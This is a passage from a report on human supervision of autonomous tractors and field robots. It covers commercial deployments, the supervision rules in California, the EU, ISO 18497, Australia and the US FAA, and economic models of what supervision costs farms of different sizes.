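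Mann and colleagues' interface sends data through a web server so that a supervisor can use it anywhere with an internet connection. An on-screen emergency stop that relies on such a connection will fail if the connection does. It is a useful extra, but people near the machine need physical stop buttons, and a supervisor beside the field could carry a separate radio stop. Before the first job in a new field, it helps to drive around the edge with the phone and radio and mark on the map where either loses signal.

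### Four current examples

Farms are now using these machines commercially, though accounts of what people do around them are mostly from the companies involved.

| System | Number of machines | Task | Known human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Sugar, Florida | Five tractors | Preparing and cultivating sugarcane land | One supervisor at a command station oversees several tractors |
| Quint Pottinger, Kentucky | One tractor | Planting 2,000 acres of row crops | Checks the cameras and starts the tractor each morning |
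| PTx OutRun | Not known | Tillage | Provides a map and starts the job |
| John Deere | Not known | Tillage | Brings and sets up the tractor, then starts, monitors and adjusts it by phone |

U.S. Sugar's fleet is the clearest case of one person supervising several machines. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that the company has fitted four John Deere 8R tractors and one larger 9R with a system from Autonomous Solutions Inc. The tractors work 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The company spent 18 months on research and development and expects to extend the technology across its 255,000 acres over the next decade. It calls the fleet the largest commercial use of driverless tractors in the American sugar industry.

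If one supervisor is always on duty to oversee five tractors, the job takes 168 hours a week. That requires just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Five tractors with drivers would need 21 people for the same hours, so the saving could be large. But somebody also has to refuel the tractors, clear blockages and move them between fields, and Power Progress gives no number for these staff. U.S. Sugar is retraining its tractor drivers for other roles, which may include some of this work.

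Pottinger's farm is a better test of whether a family can manage without a company running the operation. After three years of drought, he fitted a driverless kit to a smaller tractor with an eight-row planter. Morgan calls him the first farmer in the United States to plant an entire crop autonomously. The tractor planted from about 6 a.m. to midnight. With rows 76 cm apart and a speed of 8 km/h, planting 2,000 acres without stops would take at least 166 hours, which is just over nine of these 18-hour days, or nearly seventeen days for a driver working ten hours a day.

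This example involves one person supervising one tractor, so it provides no evidence about supervising several. The farmer benefits by running cheaper equipment for long hours and doing other work meanwhile. Nobody could watch a screen attentively for 18 hours a day, so the arrangement must depend on alerts or occasional checks. The combine still has a driver during harvest.

PTx OutRun is a kit from the machinery maker Agco that makes an existing tillage tractor driverless. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, says it can plan and carry out a simple field task from a map with little human input. Whether one person can supervise several tractors depends on how often each one needs input, and "little" could mean once a day or once an hour.

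In *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage*, John Deere promotes its system as a way to do two jobs at once and so shorten the spring and autumn tillage seasons. The claim is plausible for a farmer who plants one field while the tractor cultivates the next, which is close to the designers' in-field arrangement. It would be less plausible if alerts kept interrupting the planting. TechRadar describes a farmer who leaves soil preparation to the machine at night and does other work by day, but doesn't report how often the farmer has to get up to respond to alerts.

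Measured results from real farm work are much rarer than such statements. Nunoo cites a 2012 test by Moorehead and colleagues in which orchard tractors with a remote supervisor were 30% more productive than tractors with drivers. Better routes, a steady pace and no breaks contributed to the gain. The result is useful for mowing and spraying between fixed rows of trees, but the productivity figure doesn't show how hard the supervisor worked.

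There appear to be no public figures for the four current systems on interventions per machine-hour, the share of interventions that need a visit, or how long a stopped machine waits. Without the intervention rate, a staffing ratio doesn't show how busy a supervisor is. The supervisor of U.S. Sugar's five tractors would get a call about every 96 minutes if each tractor needed help once every eight hours, but every four minutes, day and night, if each needed it every 20 minutes.

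## What the law requires of a farm robot's supervisor

Whether a farmer may supervise a tractor from the office depends partly on where the farm is. In a California vineyard where people are pruning, someone has to ride on the tractor even if it steers itself. Under European Union rules that apply from 20 January 2027, the supervisor of a purpose-built field robot can be in another building. An Australian industry code leaves most of the decision to the farm's risk assessment.

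Anyone setting up supervision has to check the local rules for where the supervisor must be (on the machine, on site or only reachable), whether they must watch continuously, and what they may order the machine to do. Rules written for tractors with drivers barely cover the last two, because a driver can see the field and controls everything.

### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when it is moving under its own power. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* gives the text of the rule, which lets the operator stand elsewhere on the machine if they can start, stop, speed up and slow down from there. The rule dates from the 1970s and, according to Agri-Pulse, was meant to prevent rollovers and keep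 workers from jumping off moving machines.

One exception lets the operator leave the machine, but only if a furrow guides it. The operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby, stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, and be able to reach them without climbing over anything. The machine may not exceed 2 mph (3.2 km/h). The Mendocino Voice (2026) gives these limits without mentioning furrows, which makes the exception sound wider than it is. On a plain reading, a slow robot that steers by satellite doesn't qualify.

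Even where the exception applies, it saves little labour. With an implement 6 metres wide, a machine travels about 67 km to cover a 40-hectare field. At 2 mph that takes about 21 hours, and someone has to walk beside the machine the whole time.

### Empty fields and the Bonterra robots

Cal/OSHA enforces the code to protect employees, so it matters whether any are in the field. Agri-Pulse reports that a 2024 agency memo allows driverless tractors to work only when no workers are in the zone of danger. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees isn't a "place of employment", so it falls outside Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction. The agency had not confirmed her reading when the article appeared on 31 August 2026.

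She had in mind a pilot programme at Bonterra Organic Estates, where six Thorvald robots, made by Saga Robotics, work after dark in 200 acres of organic vineyard near Hopland. Each weighs about 900 pounds (410 kg) and carries ultraviolet lamps, which replace spraying by damaging the DNA of mildew on the vines. Godwin thinks this kind of night work is consistent with the empty-field reading.

But according to the same article, a person in the field controls the robots. If that person is an employee, the field isn't strictly empty. This arrangement may still fit the memo's wording, since someone at the gate could be at work but outside the zone of danger. A grower who wants a supervisor on site therefore needs to know how far that zone extends, and would do well to get Cal/OSHA's answer in writing.

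### Two denied petitions

The machinery industry has twice asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which decides on changes to these rules, for an exception. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers brought the first petition, according to *FWEDA* (2022), an article about an equipment dealers' association. The board denied that petition in 2019, after Cal/OSHA found too little research on the safety of driverless farm equipment.

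Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, filed the second petition in December 2021. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* describes the company's proposal. The technology would first work for up to 500 hours or one year with an operator on board. It would then work another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site who received an alert about every obstacle. A single close call would stop the technology from advancing. The tractor would also need sensors to detect people, a way to stay inside its boundary, and emergency stop buttons on both sides and the rear. It would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres).

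These are sensible precautions, but the test is weaker than it looks. A tractor that has close calls at random, on average once every 1,000 hours, would still have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without one. A trial of one tractor can expose a bad design, but it can't show that the tractor is as safe as one with a driver.

Cal/OSHA recommended denial because the data were too few to show that the tractor was as safe as a human operator. The board's staff instead recommended an advisory committee to discuss matters such as warnings, emergency stops, restarts and supervision. In June 2022 the board voted 4–3 to deny the petition, calling a rule change premature, and told its staff to monitor a trial that Monarch was already running.

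The trial has not settled the matter. According to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Board Staff Evaluation* (2022), Cal/OSHA approved the trial in August 2021 for two employers, to last up to five years unless extended. The tractors worked in fields without workers, as a later Agri-Pulse article reports, so the trial provides little evidence of how they behave near people. In November 2025 Monarch gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers at its two Livermore addresses.

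### The dispute over missing data

In November 2024 the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. The committee included manufacturers, growers' associations, unions, engineers and farmworker organisations such as the UFW Foundation, California Rural Legal Assistance and Líderes Campesinas. It met three times, last in Salinas in August 2025. It found almost no figures on injuries from driverless tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish these machines from ordinary ones.

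Agri-Pulse describes the four options that the staff then put to the board:

- Only light, low-powered, slow machines could work in fields with people.
- A safety driver or nearby observer would be compulsory during testing, roughly as for driverless cars.
- Cal/OSHA would have to approve every driverless machine before commercial use, and companies would promptly report accidents and near misses.
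- The board would take no new action for now.

The size limit could exclude machines that most people would call small. At the November 2024 meeting, one proposal was to consider only machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 mph. Bonterra's robots weigh nearly twice the proposed weight limit, but only about a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig.

Employers argue that the current rule exposes drivers to rollovers and pesticide when they could supervise the machine safely from elsewhere. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it "an absurd situation" that similar machines may run without a rider in parks and along roadsides but not on farms. Employers also doubt that Cal/OSHA has the staff to approve each machine. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said that start-ups that raise money every 18 months would fail if they had to wait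 a year or more for a permit.

Worker representatives are more concerned about the people around the machine. Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local Union No. 3 wanted more information on accidents and near misses before the board decided. Two union-affiliated board members criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trial (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Rice Farming reports that labour advocates have also warned that driverless machines could put farmworkers out of work.

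Both safety arguments can be right because they concern different people. Taking the driver off a tractor protects the driver but may increase the danger to a crew working nearby. To compare these effects, the board would need to know how reliably the machines detect people who are crouching, carrying crates or hidden by leaves.

Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers says that unions want data from Californian workplaces that the law prevents anyone from collecting. He is partly right. A company can apply for an experimental variance, but Monarch's took two years of planning and discussion. Agtonomy, which makes driverless systems for tractors, applied for one in January 2025.

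A company could also collect some of the data under the present rule, which requires an operator at the controls but doesn't require that person to steer. It could run its system beside a working crew with an operator on board and count how often the operator had to brake. This would save no labour and wouldn't show what happens with nobody on board, but it would show how well the tractor detects people, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

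Formal rulemaking had not begun at the last report, and The Mendocino Voice found no item on driverless farm equipment in the board's agendas from January to August 2026. The board's next meeting was due on 17 September. The rule does not appear to have changed since, but a grower should check the later agendas before relying on that.

### The European supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Unlike California's rule, it defines a separate role for someone who oversees a machine without operating it. "Autonomous mobile machinery" is mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The "supervisor" is the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The "supervisory function" is "remote non permanent surveillance"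 through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

The supervisor therefore doesn't have to be in the field or watch all the time. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires the device to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous needs intervention. The supervisor can use the device to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The device may allow these actions only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen.

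The table applies a literal reading of this list to a tractor-sized field robot that has stopped at a fallen branch.

| What the farmer wants to do | Within the supervisory function? |
|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Yes |
| Restart it after seeing on camera that the "branch" is a shadow | Yes |
| Move it off a farm track to a safe place | Yes |
| Steer it round the branch with a joystick and carry on working | No; this is remote control |
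| Make the cultivator run deeper | Not on the list |

A maker can still offer a joystick, but the farmer who uses it is a "driver" under the regulation and an operator in the sense used here. Stricter rules then require the machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control of it or if it goes too long without a signal confirming the connection. Remote depth adjustment, which some farm apps already offer, is harder to classify, and a maker would need to justify it separately.

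The section also requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This probably means that the system must be switched on and able to deliver alerts. The supervisor can still look away, because the definition describes surveillance as non-permanent. It is unclear from the text whether a two-minute gap in mobile coverage makes the function inactive. If it does, a robot that keeps operating through such gaps would not comply, and a farm with patchy coverage would need its own radio link.

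Section 3.2.4 begins with "where relevant", so a maker might argue that some machines need no supervisory function. The section also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

### Fences, detection and tractors

The regulation requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has given an order, so it doesn't rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision. If the farmer taps "start" while a child is standing behind the robot, the robot must still protect the child.

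The risk assessment determines whether the machine must work inside a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. Enclosing a field is expensive (a square field of 40 hectares has a perimeter of 2.5 km), so most makers will probably choose detection. A boundary drawn on a satellite map keeps the robot in but isn't a substitute for a fence, because people can still enter the field.

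Many driverless tractors may fall outside these rules. Article 2 excludes agricultural tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the EU's approval law for tractors, but not the machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built weeding robot that isn't a tractor under that law comes under the Machinery Regulation, but a standard tractor fitted with a driverless kit may not. A buyer should ask the seller which law the declaration of conformity refers to, and whether the declaration covers the tractor, the kit and the mounted machinery together.

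The regulation mainly governs how makers design and sell machines. Article 5 lets each member state add rules to protect people who use the machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. National workplace law could therefore still require someone on site for a robot designed for remote supervision.

### ISO 18497

Makers need more detailed design guidance than either of these laws provides. The international standard for driverless farm machines is ISO 18497. Its current edition, from 2024, has four parts, which replace the single document of 2018. The first, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers vocabulary and design principles, including those for operator presence, start-up and monitoring. The other parts cover obstacle protection, operating zones, and verification and validation.

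The standard does not use the six levels of driving automation applied to cars, on the grounds that a machine's mix of automated functions is not enough to determine its risks. In the standard, "autonomous" describes how functions work during a task and is not a grade for the whole machine. This avoids confusion over what "level 3" means for a car and for a farm machine.

The vocabulary of ISO 18497 doesn't quite match the EU's. The standard counts giving a machine information to deal with an exception as "operator interaction", but not programming it before it starts. A farmer who tells a stopped robot that the branch it detected is a shadow is thus acting as an operator under the standard and as a supervisor under the EU regulation. A contract that assigns duties to "the operator" should state which definition it uses.

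Part 1 of ISO 18497 leaves detailed requirements to future standards for particular kinds of machine. It also excludes public roads, forestry and machines made before its publication. A seller's statement that a robot meets the standard is useful, but it doesn't specify how often a farmer should look at the screen, so the farmer also needs the maker's instructions on operating zones and monitoring.

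In California, employers want the board to accept machines that meet international standards. In 2022 the board's staff noted that the 2018 edition contained no specific benchmarks. The new parts on obstacle protection and verification strengthen the employers' case, but Part 1 relies on later standards, which suggests that the technical work is unfinished.

### Australia's code and its origin in mining

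Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021), written by growers and machinery makers, is a guide to meeting duties under workplace safety law. Courts may use a code of practice as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and which precautions were reasonable. A farm may use another method if it is at least as safe.

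Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned* quotes Rohan Rainbow, who led the work, calling the code "a surrogate for regulation". The code's status is therefore less certain than a statute's. Grain Central reports that the growers' body began talks with Western Australia to seek formal endorsement. An industry document may carry less weight in court than an approved one, so a farmer should check whether their state has approved the code.

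The code doesn't specify whether a supervisor must be on the farm or how often they must look at a machine. It gives supervisors duties like a foreman's, such as confirming that workers are competent, keeping the risk register accurate and reporting equipment failures. The closest it comes to addressing remote supervision is listing, as a risk, restarting a machine from a position "without appropriate situational awareness". In practice, the farmer should be able to see what is around a tractor before restarting it.

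The code is more specific about the area around the machine. The farm designates an "autonomous operating zone", controls who enters it, and separates driverless machines from other work where possible. Staff need an introduction to the system before they enter the zone. The farm also needs procedures for isolating the zone and shutting the machines down, and should practise them in drills. A written project plan must cover supervision, among other things. The overall arrangement should be at least as safe as conventional farming, even when communications fail.

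On public roads, a manual operator should have the machine in full view and under control at all times. For spraying, the code places legal responsibility on the person who mixes the pesticide and starts the machine. That person must still judge whether the weather is suitable, so a supervisor needs to keep track of the wind after starting a sprayer.

Much of this comes from the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). That code followed a serious collision at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. PACE Today reports that a control-room operator had programmed a driverless truck there to turn right, so a remote person's instruction can be part of the hazard in a mine too. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the mining code is partly meant to help mines meet the approval requirements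 for their project plans. The farm code adopts the idea of such a plan.

The model suits a large grain property better than a family farm. A mine has gates, a control room and staff who can run drills, while a farm may have two workers, a visiting vet and a neighbour walking a dog along the fence. The farm code identifies visitors and the public as a risk, but it divides duties among managers, supervisors and technicians, and on a small farm one person may have to do them all.

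### American federal rules and the drone limit

American farms outside California have more freedom. The board's staff found in 2022 that federal farm safety rules require guards on moving parts and safety training but don't specifically address driverless equipment. An employer still has those duties when nobody is in the cab.

Federal law is much more specific about drones. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* prohibits a person from acting as pilot or visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. The agency grants exceptions, such as its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which lets the company Flytrex exceed the limit.

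Spray drones often weigh more than 55 pounds (25 kg) and need their own exemption. FAA (2024) describes a request from Hylio, a Texas drone company, to let one pilot fly three such drones at once, at night and without a separate observer, but within the pilot's sight. The Packer's *Three's A Crowd* reports that the FAA agreed. According to Rupprecht Law, new exemptions for heavy spray drones have followed this pattern since May 2024, allowing one to three at a time. In November 2024, the FAA granted the first limited exemption for spraying beyond the pilot's sight.

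A limit of three is lower than the five to ten simulated drones that pilots could follow in the FleetScape experiment. Caution makes sense because a drone in trouble can't stop where it is, as a tractor can. But a fixed limit doesn't vary with how often each drone needs help.

### The rules side by side

The table summarises the law in December 2026, except that the EU entries show the rules that apply from 20 January 2027. Where an entry is "Not specified", employers still have duties under general workplace safety law.

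| Rules | Where must the person be? | Must they watch continuously? | What may they order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, workers nearby | On the machine; within 10 feet for furrow-guided equipment at up to 2 mph | They must stay at the controls; the furrow exception also requires a good view | Anything the controls allow |
| California, empty field | Not specified, if the empty-field reading is correct | Not specified | Not specified |
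| Other US states, federal farm safety rules | Not specified; state law may add requirements | Not specified | Not specified |
| European Union, machinery covered by the regulation | Reachable through the supervisory function; national law may require more | No, but the function must be active and able to send alerts | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and safe state |
| Australia, farm code | Not specified in the field; in full view and control of the machine on public roads | Not specified; the farm's plan must cover supervision | No fixed list; remote restarts need awareness of the surroundings |
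| United States, heavy spray drones under a standard exemption | Within sight of the drones | The drones must stay within the pilot's sight | Full flight control of one to three drones |

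## What supervision costs a farm

A rule that keeps a person in the field adds a labour cost to every hectare, and a farmer who is free to choose still has to decide how much supervision is worth paying for. The basic calculation is:

Supervision cost per hectare = hourly wage × share of working time supervised ÷ (hectares per hour × robots sharing the supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor is paid £20 an hour and a robot covers one hectare an hour. Full-time supervision then costs £20 a hectare, or £6.67 if the supervisor watches three robots at once. If a single robot needs supervision only 13% of the time, the cost is £2.60 a hectare, provided the supervisor does equally useful work the rest of the time. If the supervisor just waits for alerts, the cost is still £20 a hectare.

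### Travel, downtime and weather

The £2.60 leaves out what happens when the robot stops. Suppose it is planting 40 hectares of wheat at the end of October, five stops need a visit, and the supervisor is 15 minutes away. One evening it also stops at 8 p.m. for a fault the supervisor could clear by phone, but nobody sees the alert until 6 a.m. Rain then makes the field too wet to plant, and the last ten hectares have to wait until November.

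Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Economics of Autonomous Equipment for Arable Farms*, put the yield loss from planting wheat in November instead of October at 4.18%. With the paper's figures of 9.1 tonnes a hectare and £155 a tonne, the loss is about £59 a hectare.

| Cost | Assumption | For 40 hectares | Per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 13% of 40 hours | £104 | £2.60 |
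| Travel | Five return trips of 30 minutes | £50 | £1.25 |
| Downtime | Five waits of 15 minutes, at £20 per machine-hour | £25 | £0.63 |
| Missed weather window | Ten hectares planted a month late | £590 | £14.75 |
| Total | | £769 | £19.23 |

Keeping a supervisor in the field throughout would cost £800, so one missed alert uses up nearly all the saving. In a dry week the same ten-hour stop would cost very little, because the robot could finish the next day. A delay matters more at harvest. The same researchers assume a 10% loss for harvesting a month late, or about £141 per hectare of wheat, though they had no measured figure to base this on.

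### The Harper Adams farm model

Researchers at Harper Adams University in England modelled a whole grain farm because a calculation for one field can't show whether the farmer has time to supervise in October, when other fields also need work. The model draws on a project called Hands Free Hectare. UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial* describes how, in that project, the university and the company Precision Decisions grew and harvested a crop using only autonomous vehicles and drones. The team fitted a small conventional tractor and combine with satellite positioning, an autopilot, laser sensors and stop buttons, at a cost of about £23,000 for the two machines.

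The model is a linear program, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. It chooses the plan with the highest gross margin, which is crop sales minus variable costs such as seed and fertiliser:

Maximise Π = Σ cⱼXⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼXⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, and Xⱼ ≥ 0

Here Xⱼ is the area under plan j, such as wheat planted in October in rotation with oilseed rape planted in September. Each hectare under that plan earns a margin of cⱼ and uses aᵢⱼ of resource i, of which the farm has bᵢ. The resources are land, human labour, machine time and cash, though cash never runs short in the main results. The researchers subtract fixed costs, including machinery and rent, after the model finds the best plan.

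Weather limits both labour and machine time. The model counts only "good field days", and for each month it uses the number a farmer can expect in four years out of five. October has 19. Drivers work about 10 hours on such a day and robots 22, except at harvest, when dew limits both to about 10.

Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues assumed, from their experience with the project, that each robot needs supervision for 10% of its time in the field. Small robots are slow, so even 10% of their field time is a significant amount of labour. The next table compares the labour needed to plant one hectare, using the model's work rates and its wage of £9.75 an hour.

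| Arrangement | Human time per hectare | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with a 6-metre drill | 0.53 hours | £5.17 |
| 1.5-metre robotic drill, supervised 10% of the time | 0.33 hours | £3.18 |
| The same robot, supervised 50% of the time | 1.63 hours | £15.89 |
| The same robot, supervised full time | 3.26 hours | £31.79 |
| Three such robots sharing a full-time supervisor | 1.09 hours | £10.60 |

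The small robot saves labour only when it needs little attention. Its larger advantage is that the machinery is cheaper. In the model, a complete autonomous set costs £91,162, compared with £359,500 for the smaller set of standard, human-driven machines and £723,500 for the larger set.

### Why full-time supervision hurts small farms most

*Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) used the model to compare supervision for 10%, 50% and 100% of machine time in the field, on farms of 66, 159, 284 and 500 hectares. The first three sizes are averages for farms in the English West Midlands, for English cereal farms, and for English cereal farms over 100 hectares.

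With full-time supervision on site, wheat from the 66-hectare farm cost more to produce than it did with conventional machinery. On the 500-hectare farm, wheat cost about £11 a tonne less, or about £100 a hectare at the model's yield. The researchers concluded that requiring full-time supervision removes almost all the benefit for small and medium farms.

The difference comes largely from sharing a supervisor. At the 50% and 100% levels, the study assumed that one person could supervise all the farm's robots, which always worked at the same time. The largest farm needs three sets of robots, so it spreads one supervisor's wage over all three, while the smallest pays the same hourly wage for one set. A rule requiring a supervisor for each robot would remove that advantage and make the results worse for large farms too.

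Fencing fields to protect people would be even more expensive. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues priced a 1.9-metre deer fence with one gate at £9,070 for a 4-hectare field. Fencing every field on the smallest farm would cost about £136,000, roughly one and a half times the price of the robots.

The study also examined whether higher yields could pay for more supervision, since light robots compact the soil less than heavy tractors. If yields rose by 10%, wheat grown under full-time supervision would cost £152 a tonne on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest, and robots would be competitive at every farm size tested. But nobody had tested that yield gain in the field, and the small farm would still have much higher costs than the large one.

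### How much supervision is worth paying for

Full-time supervision is one extreme, but a farmer may want more than 10% supervision even where the law doesn't require it. *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* uses the Harper Adams model to find the most profitable level of supervision without regulation. It compares four scenarios, each with different requirements for human intervention, with two baselines to find when a farmer would switch from remote to on-site supervision.

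The best level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of machine field time, so no single percentage suits every robot. In the £20-an-hour example, supervision at those levels would cost between £2.60 and £17 a hectare.

A simple calculation shows how the factors behind this range interact: how often the robots stop, where the supervisor is and how many robots there are. Suppose a supervisor on site costs £20 an hour and can do no other work. A remote supervisor can do other work worth £20 an hour, but each stop requires a return trip and a six-minute fix, and the robot stands idle until the supervisor arrives. The table gives the average time between stops at which the two arrangements cost the same. If the robots stop more often than this, on-site supervision is cheaper.

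| One-way travel time | Value of a lost machine-hour | Break-even time between stops, one robot | Break-even time between stops for each of three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | £20 | 21 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | £20 | 51 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| 15 minutes | £59 (late October planting) | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| 30 minutes | £20 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |

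In the second row, for example, each stop costs £17 with a remote supervisor, made up of £10 in travel, £2 for the fix and £5 in lost machine time. A supervisor on site is therefore cheaper above about 1.2 stops an hour. Three robots reach that rate when each stops every two and a half hours, so a machine that is reliable enough to leave alone may need someone nearby when it works in a group. The table leaves out the extra waiting when two robots stop at once, which also favours having a supervisor on site.

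A farmer with three weeding robots that clog every two hours should probably stay near the field, whatever the law requires. If the farmer can repair fences there, and that work is worth half as much as their usual work, being on site costs only £10 an hour net and the break-even times double. A better clutch or camera can therefore save more than a cheaper supervisor, and *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* also concludes that manufacturers should prioritise reliability.

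### When supervision uses up the labour saved

*Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation* (Ørum, Tamirat and colleagues, 2023) uses a Dutch model to estimate how quickly a robot's labour saving can disappear. The modelled 200-hectare farm could use a tractor, a €150,000 robot called Robotti, or both, for jobs such as seeding and hoeing. The model assumes that one person can supervise only one robot, for up to 40 hours a week.

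| Supervision per hour of robot work | Human labour per year | Change from tractor only |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor only | 657 hours | – |
| 5 minutes | 516 hours | −21% |
| 15 minutes | 611 hours | −7% |
| 30 minutes | 669 hours | +2% |

If a robot needs 30 minutes of supervision per hour, the cheapest plan uses it for only a few jobs. A farm would then need 800 hectares to keep one robot fully occupied, compared with 247 hectares at 5 minutes per hour. If one person could supervise five robots at 5 minutes per hour each, the cheapest plan would use robots for all the jobs studied.

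The farmer also has to move the robot between fields, which takes 30 minutes per move in the model, compared with 6 for a tractor. Hoeing a 10-hectare field takes the robot nearly seven hours and requires about 33 minutes of supervision. The farmer therefore spends almost as long moving the robot as supervising it, and a more reliable robot would reduce only the supervision time.

Even when robots save labour overall, they can add to the farmer's own work. Maritan, Spykman and colleagues (2025), in *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding*, modelled a commercial robot, the FarmDroid FD20, growing sugar beet on Bavarian farms of 36.9 hectares. On the organic farm, hired hand-weeding fell from 18 to 2.7 working days per hectare of beet. The family's own work rose from about 0.8 days per hectare to between 3.3 and 3.6, because someone had to supervise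 the robot, help it and move it between fields. Over the farm's whole beet crop, this added about 23 days of family work a year.

The robot raised the organic farm's average annual return from €7,577 to €10,373, but this excludes the cost of the family's time. When the researchers priced that time, starting from a wage of €21 an hour, each tonne of beet cost 3–5% more to produce with the robot. On the conventional farm, where the robot mostly replaced cheap herbicide spraying, the return fell from a profit of €8,663 to a loss of €2,750. A farmer who can't find hand-weeders may still prefer the robot if someone in the family has those 23 days free.

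### Large machines on American farms

The British results depend on small robots replacing larger, more expensive machinery. In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) studied a farm that keeps its large machines and pays to make them autonomous. They adapted the Harper Adams model to a 2,610-hectare maize and soybean farm in Indiana and ran 72,026 scenarios.

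Their most favorable scenario for autonomy assumes that machines need intervention for 10% of their working time, work as efficiently as human drivers and run 21 hours a day. The equipment costs $30,000 per machine, plus a subscription of $2.47 per hectare for each field operation. In the scenario they consider likely in the short term, the machines are 80% as efficient and run 18 hours a day, the equipment costs $40,000 and the subscription is $7.41 per hectare. The table compares the owner's return with that of a conventional farm paying hired workers $30 an hour.

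| Arrangement | Hired labour per year | Change in return per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, workers available | 1,536 hours | – |
| Autonomous, best case | 67 hours | −$7.70 |
| Autonomous, likely case | 131 hours | −$63.41 |
| Best case without subscription | 67 hours | +$15.02 |
| Likely case without subscription | 131 hours | +$4.68 |
| Conventional, no workers available | 0 | −$1,631.20 |
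| Autonomous, likely case, no workers available | 0 | −$81.60 |

Autonomy eliminates more than 90% of hired hours but still loses money, because large machines already use very little labour per hectare. The conventional farm spends about $46,000 in total on hired labour, or $17.66 a hectare. The autonomy subscription alone costs about $23 a hectare in the best case and $68 in the likely case.

Strine and colleagues calculate that wages would have to exceed $44 an hour before autonomous machines paid off in the best case. The same arithmetic gives about $148 an hour for the likely case, if the hours stay the same. But when no workers are available at any wage, even an expensive autonomous system is far better than conventional machines, because the owner alone can farm all 2,610 hectares with it and only 1,084 without it.

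Spare machine hours could also let the farm grow. In the best case, the automated machines could work 4,699 hectares, compared with 3,262 for conventional ones, and the farm would earn much more. In the likely case, the gain from growing depends on how fast the machines wear out. If their annual cost rises in proportion to the area they work, the expanded automated farm earns about $85,000 less than an expanded conventional farm.

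### Where farm size changes the answer

Every Indiana scenario that comes close to making a profit assumes human intervention for only 10% of machine time, the same level at which small robots are attractive in England. Above that level, conventional machinery becomes more competitive in both places.

They differ on who benefits from autonomy. In England, lightly supervised small robots let a medium-sized farm produce wheat at close to the lowest cost without buying a large tractor. In Indiana, the farm already spreads the cost of its large tractors over thousands of hectares, so autonomy saves it less. A small farm can therefore gain more from a robot, but a rule requiring full-time supervision would also hurt it more. A very large farm can share a supervisor among many machines, but it may have little reason to replace drivers if it can hire them.

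Field size has a separate effect on costs. *Economic Implications of Field Size for Autonomous Arable Crop Equipment* (Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2021) found that on farms with small fields, large tractors were not profitable, and conventional wheat grown with hired labour cost £30–40 a tonne more than wheat grown with autonomous equipment. In Indiana, enlarging the fields from 54 to 81 hectares changed the autonomous farm's return by less than $0.20 a hectare, presumably because moving between such large fields already takes up little of the working time.

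### How far to trust the models

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because all except the Dutch one share an author, James Lowenberg-DeBoer, and use versions of the same model. The model doesn't always favour robots, since its results for Indiana were unfavourable to them, but a mistaken assumption in it could affect several results at once.

Reliability is the first assumption to check. The 10% supervision figure came from a demonstration run by the people who built the equipment, and Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues acknowledged that other farms' experience might differ. Commercial data are scarce because companies often test machines under confidentiality agreements. Strine and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that autonomous machines were less efficient than human drivers, so they tested efficiencies from 50% to 100%. This is reasonable given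 the lack of data, but testing more scenarios doesn't make any of them more likely.

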